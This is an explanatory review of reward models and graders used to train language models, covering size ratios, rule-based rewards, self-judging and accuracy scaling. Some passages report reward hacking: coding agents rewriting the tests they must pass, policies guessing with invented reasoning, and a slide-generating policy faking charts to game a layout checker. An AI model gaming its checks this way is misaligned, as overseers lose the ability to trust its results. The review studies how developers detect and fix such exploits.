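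The team's second algorithm, reward-aware preference optimization (RPO), uses the scores to set a target for that gap. For each response, it takes the log of how much more probable the response has become since the start of training and multiplies it by a constant β. It trains the policy to make the difference between the two responses on this measure match the difference in their scores. If the scores are 4 and 3, with no further scaling, the target difference is 1. If the difference exceeds the target, RPO reduces it, whereas DPO would keep increasing it. This limits how far a small scoring error can move the policy, though a large error still gives it a wrong target. The team ran three rounds of RPO on a dataset of 300,000 examples. The team doesn't describe any PPO run in which the 340-billion-parameter reward model scored the policy's responses.

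NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter reward models have had more online use, but with policies of the same size. *HelpSteer2* (2024) trained both a reward model and a policy from Meta's Llama 3 70B, using PPO as one of three ways to train the policy. *HelpSteer2-Preference* used PPO and REINFORCE to train Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct against its best reward model.

In *Llama-Nemotron*, NVIDIA trained two policies against the same reward model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, which was larger than one policy and smaller than the other. To make the policies run faster, NVIDIA had shrunk Llama models of 70 and 405 billion parameters to 49 and 253 billion by removing attention from some layers and narrowing others. The ratio of reward model to policy size was 1.4 for the 49B policy, called Super, and 0.28 for the 253B policy, called Ultra. A developer with one good reward model can use it for every policy,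 as OpenAI did with its 6-billion-parameter model.

The team trained Super with an online version of RPO for two rounds of 500 steps. Its score on Arena Hard, a benchmark on which a language model judges answers to difficult user questions, rose from 69.1 to 88.1. Such a judge can have the same biases as the reward model, so this gain alone doesn't rule out overoptimization. But the policy also improved on every other benchmark except IFEval, which tests whether answers obey precise instructions. These included tests of math, coding and science, for which nobody had optimized the reward model. Severe overoptimization would probably have damaged those skills.

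NVIDIA trained Ultra much more cautiously than Super. It used GRPO for 30 steps and set the KL divergence penalty to 0.001, compared with 0.00001 for Super. This caution could be a sensible response to a reward model a quarter of the policy's size, but NVIDIA doesn't give that as the reason. The algorithms, batch sizes and learning rates also differed, so the penalties aren't directly comparable.

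The same 70-billion-parameter reward model helped choose training data for these policies. The team had DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, write several answers to each general question and picked among them using the reward model's scores. All chat examples together made up only about 0.1% of the 33 million samples. In a follow-up paper, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), NVIDIA's researchers started their experiments from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and the 49B Super model. They trained both reward models that output a number and generative ones that write a judgement.

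### WorldPM

A developer may instead have a large model to convert into a reward model but too few human comparisons to train it well. Alibaba's Qwen team addressed this shortage in *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025). They collected about 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, and treated the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. They trained reward models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on these pairs, starting from Qwen2.5 language models.

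The researchers first compared StackExchange, Reddit and Quora as sources of preference pairs, training a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each. The StackExchange model did best on outside tests. Pairs from StackExchange's mathematics board alone worked almost as well, even on general questions. The full dataset holds about 30 billion tokens, far more than most preference datasets but far fewer than the trillions used to pretrain a language model.

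The large dataset helped with the length bias described in the first section. Early in training, the reward model picked the answer voters preferred 82% of the time when it was the longer one, but only 57% of the time when it was the shorter one. More training raised the second figure without lowering the first. The reward model had learned from the majority of pairs that longer answers are better, and it needed many more examples to learn the exceptions.

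WorldPM is mainly a starting point for training other reward models. Wang, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned it on human preference datasets of about 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 examples, and found that it helped most when data were scarce. They also trained two 72-billion-parameter reward models on Alibaba's own preference data, one starting from WorldPM and one not. They then trained the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model QwQ-32B against each with GRPO. With the WorldPM version, the policy's score rose from 56.6 to 64.5 on an internal coding benchmark and from 91.1 to 93.1 on Arena Hard. Both reward models were 2.25 times the policy's size, so the comparison measures the benefit of better training and doesn't show whether the reward model needed to be larger than the policy.

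The team also tried a reward model about 10 times the size of the policy, without training the policy. They used the 72-billion-parameter WorldPM to choose the best of 256 responses from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which corresponds to about 4.5 nats of KL divergence. This is a substantial amount of optimization, but it only selects among responses the small model could already write.

| Reward model | Size | Training data | Policies trained online (ratio) | Other published uses |
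|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | About 10 times the policy | English preference data, amount not given | 2B, 9B and 27B (about 10) | None described |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 340B | About 10,000 HelpSteer2 examples | No pairing disclosed | Filtering and ranking data for a 340B policy; public release |
| *HelpSteer2* | 70B | About 10,000 HelpSteer2 examples | 70B (1) | Iterative DPO and SteerLM, another NVIDIA training method |
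| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 70B | HelpSteer2 prompts with human preferences | 49B (1.4) and 253B (0.28) | Choosing fine-tuning data; public release |
| Reward model started from WorldPM | 72B | 15 million StackExchange pairs, then Alibaba's own data | 32B (2.25) | Best-of-n selection; WorldPM itself is public |

The list of pairings is incomplete because developers have released some reward models publicly. Anyone can download a 70B-parameter reward model and use it to train a 3B policy, and NVIDIA recommends using its 340B models to generate training data for smaller ones. The developers' papers can't show how often other people train policies online with larger reward models, or at what size ratio.

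### How much of training the reward model controls

A large reward model may score only a small part of a policy's reinforcement learning. Wang, Lin and colleagues note that developers increasingly use rules to check math and code, search to check facts, and reference answers where they exist. They argue that reward models are still essential where quality is subjective, and that progress there depends more on better annotation than on more pretraining data.

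NVIDIA has combined RLHF with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers can be checked. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a recipe that places RLHF between two stages of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, on tasks such as math, competition coding and producing correctly structured data. For Llama-Nemotron Ultra, a 253-billion-parameter policy, reinforcement learning on reasoning took about 140,000 GPU-hours, with a language model checking answers against known solutions. Training it against a 70-billion-parameter reward model took 30 steps.

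## How are sizes chosen when the grader is a language-model judge or a program?

Several developers who grade with a language-model judge have used the policy itself, or another model of the same size. OpenAI graded GPT-4 with GPT-4 in 2023, and DeepSeek made DeepSeek-V4 its own judge in 2026. The judge is then as capable as the policy and needs no extra weights in memory, but the two may miss the same errors. A program that checks an answer or runs tests has no trained parameters, so the reward-to-policy size ratio is undefined. The program's quality as a grader depends on how many kinds of failure it can detect.

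### How judges, rubrics and programs assign a reward

A generative reward model is a language model that writes its verdict as text, sometimes after written reasoning, and the developer extracts a score or a preferred answer from that text. Because the model keeps the final layer that produces words, any chat model can act as a judge with only a prompt. Developers can also train it to judge better. *ConsistRM* (2026) describes DeepSeek-GRM, which was trained with reinforcement learning to write detailed critiques and its own evaluation rules for each answer. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) lists versions with 16 and 27 billion parameters. If DeepSeek had used the larger one to train its 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.2, the ratio of reward model size to policy size would have been 0.04, close to InstructGPT's lowest.

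A rubric lists what the judge should look for. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model uses each question and a reference answer to write a rubric. It classes the criteria as essential, important, optional or pitfalls to avoid, and gives each a weight. If a rubric gives 5 points for the right diagnosis, 3 for explaining it and 1 for being concise, a concise answer with the right diagnosis but no explanation earns 6 of 9 points, which a developer could turn into a reward of 0.67.

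Grading programs are simplest when a question has a known answer. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the usual reward for math problems as the sum of two checks: whether the answer follows the required format and whether it matches the known solution. It also notes that such rules are hard to write when there are many correct solutions, as with proofs, or many equivalent ways of writing an answer.

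Developers therefore often combine graders. In *AgentOmnia* (2026), which covers training for AI agents, a program, a rubric judge or both grade each of the policy's attempts, depending on the task. If the program crashes, a language-model judge grades the attempt instead. *GLM-4.5* (2025), from the Chinese company Zhipu, combines fixed rules, a trained reward model and a critique model to train a policy to follow instructions. The policy's score on a separate instruction-following benchmark rose in step with the reward, so that benchmark showed no sign of overoptimization. Zhipu's *GLM-5* (2026) again combines rules, reward models that output a score and generative reward models, because each has different weaknesses. A combined reward has no single reward-to-policy ratio, since each component can have a different size or none.

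### GPT-4 as the grader of GPT-4

OpenAI described an early version of rubric grading in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Its policies sometimes gave advice on committing crimes and at other times refused harmless requests. OpenAI attributed this partly to incomplete instructions to the people who compared answers, so it added a reward from "rule-based reward models", which were GPT-4 itself, prompted to classify answers without worked examples.

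The classifier received the policy's answer, a human-written rubric and, optionally, the user's prompt. The rubric worked like a multiple-choice question, with four options in one example: a refusal in the desired style, a refusal in an undesired style (such as an evasive or rambling one), an answer with disallowed content, and a safe answer that isn't a refusal. OpenAI could reward the policy for refusing prompts that asked for harmful content and for answering prompts known to be safe.

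The grader and the policy were both GPT-4, so their size ratio was 1 whatever GPT-4's parameter count. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. This figure doesn't isolate the grader's effect, because OpenAI had also added new training examples and safety prompts, and GPT-4 was a more capable model to begin with.

### OpenAI's test of grader size

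OpenAI researchers published a fuller version of the method the next year. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, split their safety rules into yes-or-no statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response criticizes the user". They had found that language models judge narrow questions like these more accurately than they rate an answer against a long policy. For each statement, the grader model estimates the probability that it is true of the answer. The total reward is

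total = reward model score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

where each φ is one of these probabilities, or a broader feature computed from them, and each w is a weight. The team chose the weights so that better answers beat worse ones by a margin of at least 1. Suppose the reward model gives 0.2 to a polite refusal and 0.5 to a judgmental one. With a weight of −1.3 on "judgmental" and a grader that is certain, the judgmental refusal falls to −0.8, exactly 1 below the polite one. If the grader puts the probability at only 0.5, the judgmental refusal gets −0.15, and the gap shrinks to 0.35. The weights can't make up for a grader that often fails to recognize judgmental language.

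Mu and colleagues fitted the weights in a couple of minutes on a laptop and labeled only 518 answers by hand, to refine the grader's prompts. Most of the resources the method needs therefore go to running the grader. The team tested graders of four sizes on those answers and gave each model's size as a share of the computation used to train the largest, which was comparable in size to GPT-4.

| Grader | Training compute relative to Large | Accuracy on yes-or-no statements | Estimated size relative to the Medium policy |
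|---|---|---|---|
| XSmall | 0.001% | 43.8% | 0.04 |
| Small | 0.1% | 68.1% | 0.45 |
| Medium | 0.5% | 74.8% | 1 |
| Large | 100% | 93.6% | 14 |

The last column is an estimate that assumes training compute grows with the square of the parameter count, as it does when developers increase the training data in proportion to model size. If all four models had trained on the same amount of text, the Large grader would instead be 200 times the size of the Medium policy.

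For their main results, Mu and colleagues trained Large policies with a Large grader and a Large reward model, so both were about the same size as the policy. The grader was fine-tuned with supervised learning only for helpfulness, not safety, because such a model labeled disallowed content more precisely. Their experiments on individual design choices used Medium policies with the same Large grader and reward model, presumably because smaller policies take less compute to train many times.

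In one of these experiments, Mu and colleagues varied the grader's size while keeping the policy at Medium. As the grader grew, the policy's safety stayed roughly constant and it refused fewer harmless requests. The style of its refusals got worse at first, then improved with the Large grader. Mu and colleagues suggest that a small grader mostly encourages refusal, which the policy learns to do well, while a somewhat better grader teaches the policy to refuse less often but can't yet recognize good style.

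The Large grader did best overall, which is evidence that a grader much larger than the policy can help. But the Large reward model supplied the other part of the reward in every run, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the whole reward comes from a small model. The team also measured the policies near the end of training, averaging over five checkpoints, so the results can't show when overoptimization would have begun.

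OpenAI describes the size of these graders, like that of CriticGPT, relative to the policy or to GPT-4 rather than in parameters. These descriptions date from 2023 and 2024, so they are weak evidence about the graders that OpenAI and other closed labs use today.

### Using the policy as its own judge

DeepSeek went further than OpenAI by training the policy and the judge as one model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) covers two mixture-of-experts models. Flash has 284 billion parameters and uses 13 billion per token, while Pro has 1.6 trillion and uses 49 billion. DeepSeek graded easily checked tasks with programs and test cases. For other tasks, the policy graded answers against rubrics, replacing single-score reward models, which need many human comparisons.

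DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning to judging, so the same weights learn to answer and to judge. According to DeepSeek, the model's reasoning ability carries over to its judgments, which makes the scoring robust and reduces the human annotation needed to a small, diverse set. This is plausible because the judge improves along with the policy, while a frozen reward model falls behind as the policy improves.

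The disadvantage is that the score no longer comes from a fixed measure. A rising score from a frozen reward model means that the policy's answers have changed, but if the judge is also learning, it could instead have become more lenient. The developer needs an outside measure to tell these apart.

Judging this way takes more computation than scoring with a single pass. Suppose Pro writes a 1,000-token answer, then reads it as judge and writes a 2,000-token verdict. By the arithmetic in the previous section, counting only the parameters Pro uses for each token, the judging takes about 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP and the other work on the answer about 4.9 × 10^14. Judging therefore adds about 60%, while a single-score reward model with the same number of active parameters would add 20%.

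The delay can be longer than these figures suggest, because the judge writes its verdict one token at a time. *AgentOmnia* describes generative grading as a main bottleneck on training speed when developers use rubrics at scale. But the judge needs no separate copy of the weights, which saves at least 1.6 terabytes for a model with 1.6 trillion parameters at one byte each.

*AudioRSI* (2026), a paper on models that reason about audio, uses the policy to judge its own reasoning and a separate check to grade the final answer. The policy writes K answers to a question, then compares their reasoning in pairs. Each answer gets 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, averaged over its K − 1 opponents. With four answers, one that wins twice and ties once gets 2.5/3, or 0.83. The total reward adds this score to the reward for a correct final answer, each with a weight of 1.

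The check on the final answer limits the damage a bad critic can do, but how much depends on the weights. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, a wrong answer that wins every comparison gets the same total as a correct answer that loses every comparison, so the critic can cancel out the correctness reward. With a weight of 0.5 on the critic, a correct answer would always score at least 0.5 higher than a wrong one.

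| Policy | Language-model grader | Grader's size relative to the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 with a rubric | Same |
| Mu and colleagues, Large | Large helpful-only model | Same |
| Mu and colleagues, Medium | Large helpful-only model | About 14 times, by the estimate above |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro | The policy itself | Same |
| *AudioRSI* | The policy itself | Same |

Developers can also use a judge from the same model family as the policy without matching their sizes. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* used Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters as judges and Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion as policies.

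### Shared blind spots

A judge from the policy's own family was probably trained on much of the same text, so it may accept the policy's errors. Suppose a policy gets 10% of the facts it states wrong. A judge with the same error rate but unrelated errors would miss about 1 in 10 of those mistakes, so 1% of all statements would be false and undetected. If the policy is its own judge and always repeats its mistakes, the figure is 10%. Real cases should fall in between, because a model sometimes catches its own mistakes when it checks an answer, and models from different developers share some errors.

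Making the judge larger doesn't necessarily solve this problem. A larger judge will have more factual knowledge, but if it was trained on the same data it may have the same stylistic preferences. Wang and colleagues argue that a policy trained on a language model's judgements learns to produce what that model prefers, including its biases about wording. They also warn that when developers update the policy and its evaluator in turn, the two can end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them.

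Zhipu's *GLM-5* reports a related problem. Optimizing with only model-generated answers tended to produce recognizably machine-like writing, often verbose and formulaic. Zhipu added answers written by human experts as examples of style. These help whatever the size of the grader, because they come from outside the model family.

Developers can also check their results with a different judge. The Nemotron-3-Ultra recipe in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) trains NVIDIA's model to write mathematical proofs. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale judged four attempts at each problem, and the team kept the 9,597 problems that the model solved one to three times. If a model solves a problem every time or never, all its attempts get the same reward, so it can't learn from comparing them. During training, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judged the results on 133 separate problems, and both its scores and the training reward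 improved rapidly.

The team took its reward design from an earlier DeepSeek system for proofs, but gave zero weight to the part that rewarded the model for analyzing its own proofs. GPT-5.5 may share blind spots with the training grader, but the policy can't adapt directly to GPT-5.5 because its scores never enter the reward.

Mu and colleagues faced the same risk, because the Large grader supplied part of the training reward and also graded the automated safety tests. They acknowledged that its errors could affect both, so they had experienced researchers on the team rate answers without knowing which policy had written them. In both evaluations, the policy trained with rule-based rewards ranked above the helpful-only policy, which ranked above the policy trained with human safety data. The researchers' ratings are better evidence than the automated ones, although the raters were also the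 people who knew the safety rules best.

### What policies exploit in programs

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that a program's reliability as a grader depends on whether its rules are correct and cover enough cases. For example, a math checker that reads only the final answer rewards a lucky guess with invented reasoning as much as a sound derivation. Wang and colleagues describe policies that learn to guess in this way, and coding agents that rewrite the tests they are supposed to pass.

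The team behind *CogEvol* (2026), a system that generates slides and interactive pages for students, found such an exploit during training. It graded slides with the formula

reward = 0.6 × visual judge + 0.4 × program

where each part runs from 0 to 5. The visual judge is a model that rates the slide, and the program measures its layout, for example whether elements overlap or a table runs off the page. The policy began to fake charts with styled text, which let it avoid the rules for charts. If this raised the program's score from 2 to 5, the reward would rise by 1.2 even if the visual judge's rating didn't change. The team added a penalty for fake charts.

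The program went through five versions, each correcting whatever the policy had just learned to exploit. The program's score had enough influence to constrain the layout only after one fix repaired a bug in how it handled coordinates. The team also found that its testing software had sent the policy a template instead of the user's topic, which made the gains from reinforcement learning look larger than they were.

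Overoptimization therefore happens with programs too, and a developer can't prevent it by choosing a larger program. But people can read and edit a faulty rule in a program, while correcting a reward model usually means collecting new comparisons and retraining it, with no guarantee that the flaw will disappear.

### When a better policy makes the grader look worse

Developers who combine graders may test one on the policy's latest answers and replace it if its measured reliability has dropped. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) shows that this drop can occur even when the grader is perfect.

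One test uses tasks where success requires two conditions and the grader checks only one. For example, a math answer might have to be both boxed and correct, while the grader checks only for the box. The test measures the grader's AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

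Some failures break the condition that the grader checks, and others satisfy it but fail for the other reason. If q is the share of failures that satisfy the checked condition, then

AUC = (1 − q) × A_own + q × A_cross

A_own measures how well the grader separates successes from failures of the condition it checks, and A_cross measures how well it separates successes from the remaining failures. A perfect box checker has an A_own of 1. It gives correct and incorrect boxed answers the same score, so its A_cross is 0.5. Its AUC is therefore 1 − q/2.

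On GSM8K, which consists of grade-school math problems, q was 0.16 before training, which gives an AUC of 0.92. Training taught the policy to put almost every answer in a box, so q rose to 0.96 and the AUC of a perfect checker fell to 0.52, though the checker hadn't changed. Cieślak and Łubiński found the same pattern with learned graders, both on GSM8K and on an engine-design task where the grader predicts whether a design is feasible.

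| Measurement, before → after training | Engine design | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that succeed at the whole task | 2.6% → 9.5% | 30% → 65% |
| Answers that satisfy the checked condition | 26% → 87% | 42% → 98% |
| Learned grader's AUC | 0.80 → 0.51 | 0.92 → 0.51 |
| Perfect checker's AUC | 0.83 → 0.52 | 0.92 → 0.52 |

The learned graders were still accurate after training. The GSM8K grader told successes apart from unboxed answers with 0.995 accuracy. Even a perfect grader would score only 0.52 on the test where the score fell from 0.92 to 0.51, so a developer who saw only that fall could wrongly conclude that the policy had outgrown the grader and replace it with a larger one.

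The test can also favor a worse grader. In one engine-design comparison, a learned grader had an A_own of 0.966. Its A_cross was 0.519, slightly above chance, because it had picked up a little information about the other condition. By the formula, this grader beats a perfect checker whenever q exceeds 0.64. At the observed q of 0.97, its AUC was 0.532, against 0.515 for the perfect checker.

Retraining the grader on the policy's latest outputs can make it worse at detecting violations. Cieślak and Łubiński tested this on programs that process heart recordings and must stay within limits on memory and running time. They began with graders that detected violations perfectly, then retrained them on the improved policy's outputs, using success at the whole task as the label. On outputs from the original policy, the graders' AUC for detecting violations fell by 0.09 to 0.12 for small neural networks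 and by 0.43 to 0.48 for decision-tree models. When the retrained graders were used to help pick the best of 16 outputs, the share of chosen outputs that broke the limits was 1 to 6 percentage points higher.

Retraining graders on labels for the right condition didn't always prevent this. The AUC of one of the four retrained graders fell by 0.235 because the improved policy produced too few violations to learn from. Adding outputs from the original policy to the training data kept the AUC at 1.000 in all four cases.

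The mathematics applies to a grader of any size, but the retraining results come from small classifiers. Cieślak and Łubiński did not retrain a judge the size of a large language model or use a retrained grader in online reinforcement learning. The problem disappears if developers test each grader directly on the condition it is supposed to check.

A falling AUC can still indicate real exploitation. In another of their experiments, a model that searched freely for engine designs found some that the grader rated 99.99% likely to be feasible, but only 1.8% of them were. To distinguish the two cases, a developer can label failures of the checked condition by hand and measure A_own on them. If the current policy no longer produces such failures, the developer can add answers from earlier policies.

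## Do larger reward models predict human preferences better, and does that give better policies?

Larger reward models usually predict people's choices better, but a tenfold increase in size often adds only a few percentage points of accuracy. Better training data or a different base model can add more. More accurate reward models often produce better policies, but not reliably, because developers measure accuracy on a fixed set of responses, while training moves the policy toward responses the reward model overrates.

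### Accuracy and size at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic published a formula for the trend. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained seven reward models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times the size of the one before. Crowdworkers chatted with an assistant and picked the better of two replies at each turn. For reward models trained only on the helpfulness comparisons, accuracy roughly followed

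accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 × log(P / 10^11) + 0.015 × log(D / 80,000)

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of comparisons. If the logarithm is natural, as it is elsewhere in the paper, 80,000 comparisons give an accuracy of 65.7% at 13 million parameters and 71.5% at 52 billion. A 4,000-fold increase in size therefore adds less than 6 points. Doubling the size adds about 0.5 points, and doubling the data adds about 1.

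The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much accuracy OpenAI lost by using a 6-billion-parameter reward model for InstructGPT. It predicts 70.0% accuracy at 6 billion parameters and 72.4% at 175 billion. Getting the same gain from data would take almost five times as many comparisons. This estimate extrapolates beyond Anthropic's largest model and to another company's comparisons, so the true difference could be larger or smaller.

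The trend was less regular on other data. When Bai and colleagues trained on OpenAI's summarization comparisons, accuracy changed sharply between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters. They suggest this may be related to the 6-billion-parameter model that wrote the summaries. Larger reward models were also better at learning two conflicting goals at once. The team trained on a mixture of helpfulness comparisons and harmlessness comparisons, in which refusing is often the better reply. Giving the harmlessness data ten times as much weight raised the error rate on helpfulness by 7.4% for the smallest reward model but only 1.5% for the largest.

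Meta found a similar trend with much more data. It collected 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches for its chat models of 7 to 70 billion parameters (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *Llama 2*), and trained reward models of different sizes on the growing dataset. Larger reward models were more accurate for a similar amount of data, and accuracy had not levelled off by the last batch.

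Meta converted its chat models into reward models so that the reward model would have the same knowledge as the policy. Touvron and colleagues worried that a mismatch in knowledge could lead a reward model to favor invented facts. This concern supports using a reward model at least as knowledgeable as the policy, though pairwise accuracy on general chat might not show the benefit.

### Newer reward models on common tests

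Companies' own test sets differ, so public benchmarks are better for comparing reward models of different sizes. RewardBench, the first benchmark for reward models, contains pairs of responses on chat, safety and reasoning. In its 2025 successor, RewardBench 2, the reward model must pick the best of several responses, some of them very similar. PPE includes votes from visitors to Chatbot Arena. RM-Bench tests whether style biases the reward model's scores, and in its hard pairs the worse response has the more attractive style.

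Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained reward models on 26 million preference pairs that they curated with human annotators and language models. They used the same pairs for every model size and started from two families of language models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 3. The last row of the table shows an older reward model that another team trained on different data.

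| Starting model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Chatbot Arena votes | RM-Bench hard pairs | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 85.2% | 61.3% | 65.3% | 54.8% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 90.3% | 68.3% | 67.6% | 59.7% | 75.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 93.4% | 75.5% | 69.5% | 67.9% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 93.7% | 78.2% | 70.6% | 70.1% | 79.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 89.9% | 64.3% | 66.6% | 57.8% | 72.3% |
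| Llama 3.2 3B | 93.0% | 74.7% | 69.1% | 67.8% | 77.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.4% | 84.1% | 77.3% | 86.5% | 85.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (INF-ORM, other data) | 95.1% | 76.5% | 64.2% | 54.0% | 73.8% |

Within each family, larger reward models did better on every test in the table. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 reward model scored about 5 points higher than the 0.6-billion one on Chatbot Arena votes, but about 15 points higher on the hard pairs. On RewardBench, it scored only slightly higher than the 4-billion-parameter model, because both were already above 93%.

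The choice of starting model mattered about as much as size. At 8 billion parameters, the reward model built on Llama scored 6.5 points higher on average than the one built on Qwen3, which is more than the Qwen3 models improved between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters.

The training data also mattered. The 1.7-billion-parameter reward model beat the 70-billion-parameter one on every test except the two versions of RewardBench. In a preliminary run by Liu and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on only about 290,000 pairs beat the best earlier open 70-billion-parameter model. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs brought no improvement over their small initial dataset. In another experiment, checking pairs by hand raised the average score by 2.3 points, while having language models check them without human examples raised it by 0.1.

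The 70-billion-parameter model had different training data, so these comparisons don't show that its extra parameters bring no benefit. Liu and colleagues stopped at 8 billion parameters because of training cost and practicality, and they acknowledge evidence that larger starting models would have done better.

*Tiny Reward Models* (2025) argues for even smaller reward models, with as few as 400 million parameters, built from language models that read a text in both directions instead of predicting the next word. With training specialized to each domain, they rivalled models more than 175 times larger on RewardBench's reasoning and safety questions. They did less well at judging ordinary conversation, where developers most need a reward model because programs can check many reasoning answers.

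Alibaba's WorldPM project compared much larger reward models. Wang, Lin and colleagues pretrained some reward models on StackExchange votes, but they also fine-tuned plain Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 72 billion parameters on the same 800,000 preference pairs, so only the size of the starting model differed. The scores in the table are adjusted for response length and formatting.

| Test | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|
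| RewardBench, ordinary chat | 98.0% | 98.5% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 66.2% | 68.1% |
| GPT-4's judgements of helpfulness | 78.7% | 79.3% |
| Polished responses that are wrong or off topic | 83.4% | 87.9% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 57.3% | 62.5% |
| Exam questions from many subjects | 68.0% | 79.0% |
| RM-Bench math | 76.6% | 87.8% |
| Harmlessness | 62.9% | 60.5% |

The tenfold increase in size helped most on questions with a correct answer, adding up to 11 points, compared with 2 points or less on the first three tests. This may be because judging an exam answer requires knowledge, which larger models have more of, while choosing between two acceptable chat replies is partly a matter of taste.

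The pretraining runs on StackExchange votes showed the same split. More data helped reward models of every size spot polished but flawed responses. On six tests with correct answers, the 1.5-billion-parameter model failed to generalize to any, the 7-billion one improved weakly on two and got worse on harder ones, and the 72-billion one improved on all six. But more data didn't help any of the models on tests of subjective preference, where the 7- and 72-billion-parameter models did about equally well.

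Wang, Lin and colleagues suspect that style explains much of this last result. During training, their reward models came to rely less on length and formatting, while Chatbot Arena visitors and GPT-4 continued to favour both. After the team corrected for style, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion one, except on GPT-4's judgements, where it was still slightly behind. The uncorrected scores therefore understated the benefit of size, because the labels favoured length and formatting more than the larger reward model did.

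### Why 70% can be better than 90%

A reward model can't always predict a choice on which people disagree, so its accuracy depends heavily on the test pairs. Meta's annotators recorded how strongly they preferred one response over the other, and Touvron and colleagues broke down accuracy by strength of preference. They trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, and tested each on its own subject.

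| How much better the chosen response was | Helpfulness reward model | Safety reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

The helpfulness model's accuracy of 54.7% could be a reasonable result on near-ties, even though it is only slightly better than chance. If 60% of people would choose the more popular response in each of these pairs, a perfect reward model would be right 60% of the time, and the helpfulness model would have made about half of the possible improvement over chance.

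The average also depends on how many pairs of each kind the test contains. If half the pairs were clear and half were near-ties, the helpfulness model would score 67.7%. With 20% clear pairs and 80% near-ties, the same model would score 59.9%. As the policy improved, annotators saw more pairs of equally good responses, and the share of near-ties in Meta's data rose sharply from batch to batch.

Scores from different test sets are not comparable. Meta's helpfulness model was right 63.2% of the time on Meta's own comparisons, 72.0% on Anthropic's helpfulness data, 75.5% on OpenAI's summaries and 80.0% on a Stanford dataset. The 72-billion-parameter model in the WorldPM experiments scored 98.5% on ordinary RewardBench chat pairs and 68.1% on Chatbot Arena votes. A reward model with 70% accuracy on pairs of similarly good responses may well be better than one with 90% accuracy on pairs where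 one response is clearly better.

Disagreement among labelers limits how high these scores can go. In a sample of about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers about 63% of the time. By the reasoning applied earlier to InstructGPT's labelers, a perfect reward model would be between about 63% and 75% accurate. This range is rough, because researchers and crowdworkers may have different standards and the sample was harder than the full test set. But it suggests that Anthropic's largest reward models, which were about 72% accurate (close to InstructGPT's), had less room to improve than the roughly 28 points between them and 100%.

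Bai and colleagues also measured how one reward model's accuracy changed as the assistant got better. It was 74% accurate on replies from an early assistant, 70% on replies that an earlier reward model had picked as the best of several (usually 16), and 67% on replies from policies trained with reinforcement learning. The 7-point drop is larger than the gain their formula predicts from making a reward model 4,000 times bigger.

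They give three reasons why good replies are harder to rank. Telling sophisticated replies apart may take more ability, the training data contained fewer of them, and two high-quality replies tend to be close in quality. A larger reward model could be better at telling sophisticated replies apart, and fresh comparisons would help fill the gap in the data, but neither would make high-quality replies differ more in quality.

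### Meta's claim that better accuracy gives a better policy

Touvron and colleagues argue that a reward model's accuracy is a good guide to the final policy's quality. They note that there is no settled way to evaluate a chat model, but ranking two responses is an unambiguous task. They conclude that, "everything else being equal", improving the reward model directly improves the chat model.

The development of Llama 2 is consistent with the claim. Meta trained five successive versions of the policy with reinforcement learning, and the reward models improved along with them. But the prompts, data and training methods also changed, so Meta's results don't isolate the effect of reward model accuracy.

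Meta checked for signs of overoptimization. The team scored its policies with a second reward model, trained on varied public datasets, and found that its scores did not diverge from the first model's. When GPT-4 compared the latest policy with ChatGPT, it chose Meta's policy more than 60% of the time, a smaller margin than Meta's own reward models gave. The third version of the policy also struggled more than earlier ones to write rhyming poems, even though the policies were improving overall.

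Alibaba's QwQ-32B runs, described earlier, are a cleaner test because the two reward models differed only in whether they had WorldPM's pretraining. The policy trained with the pretrained reward model scored higher on all eight evaluations, though by only 0.1 points on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges responses to general instructions. Wang, Lin and colleagues didn't publish the two reward models' accuracies. But on public preference data, the same pretraining had raised a 72-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy on most tests, so the result supports Meta's claim.

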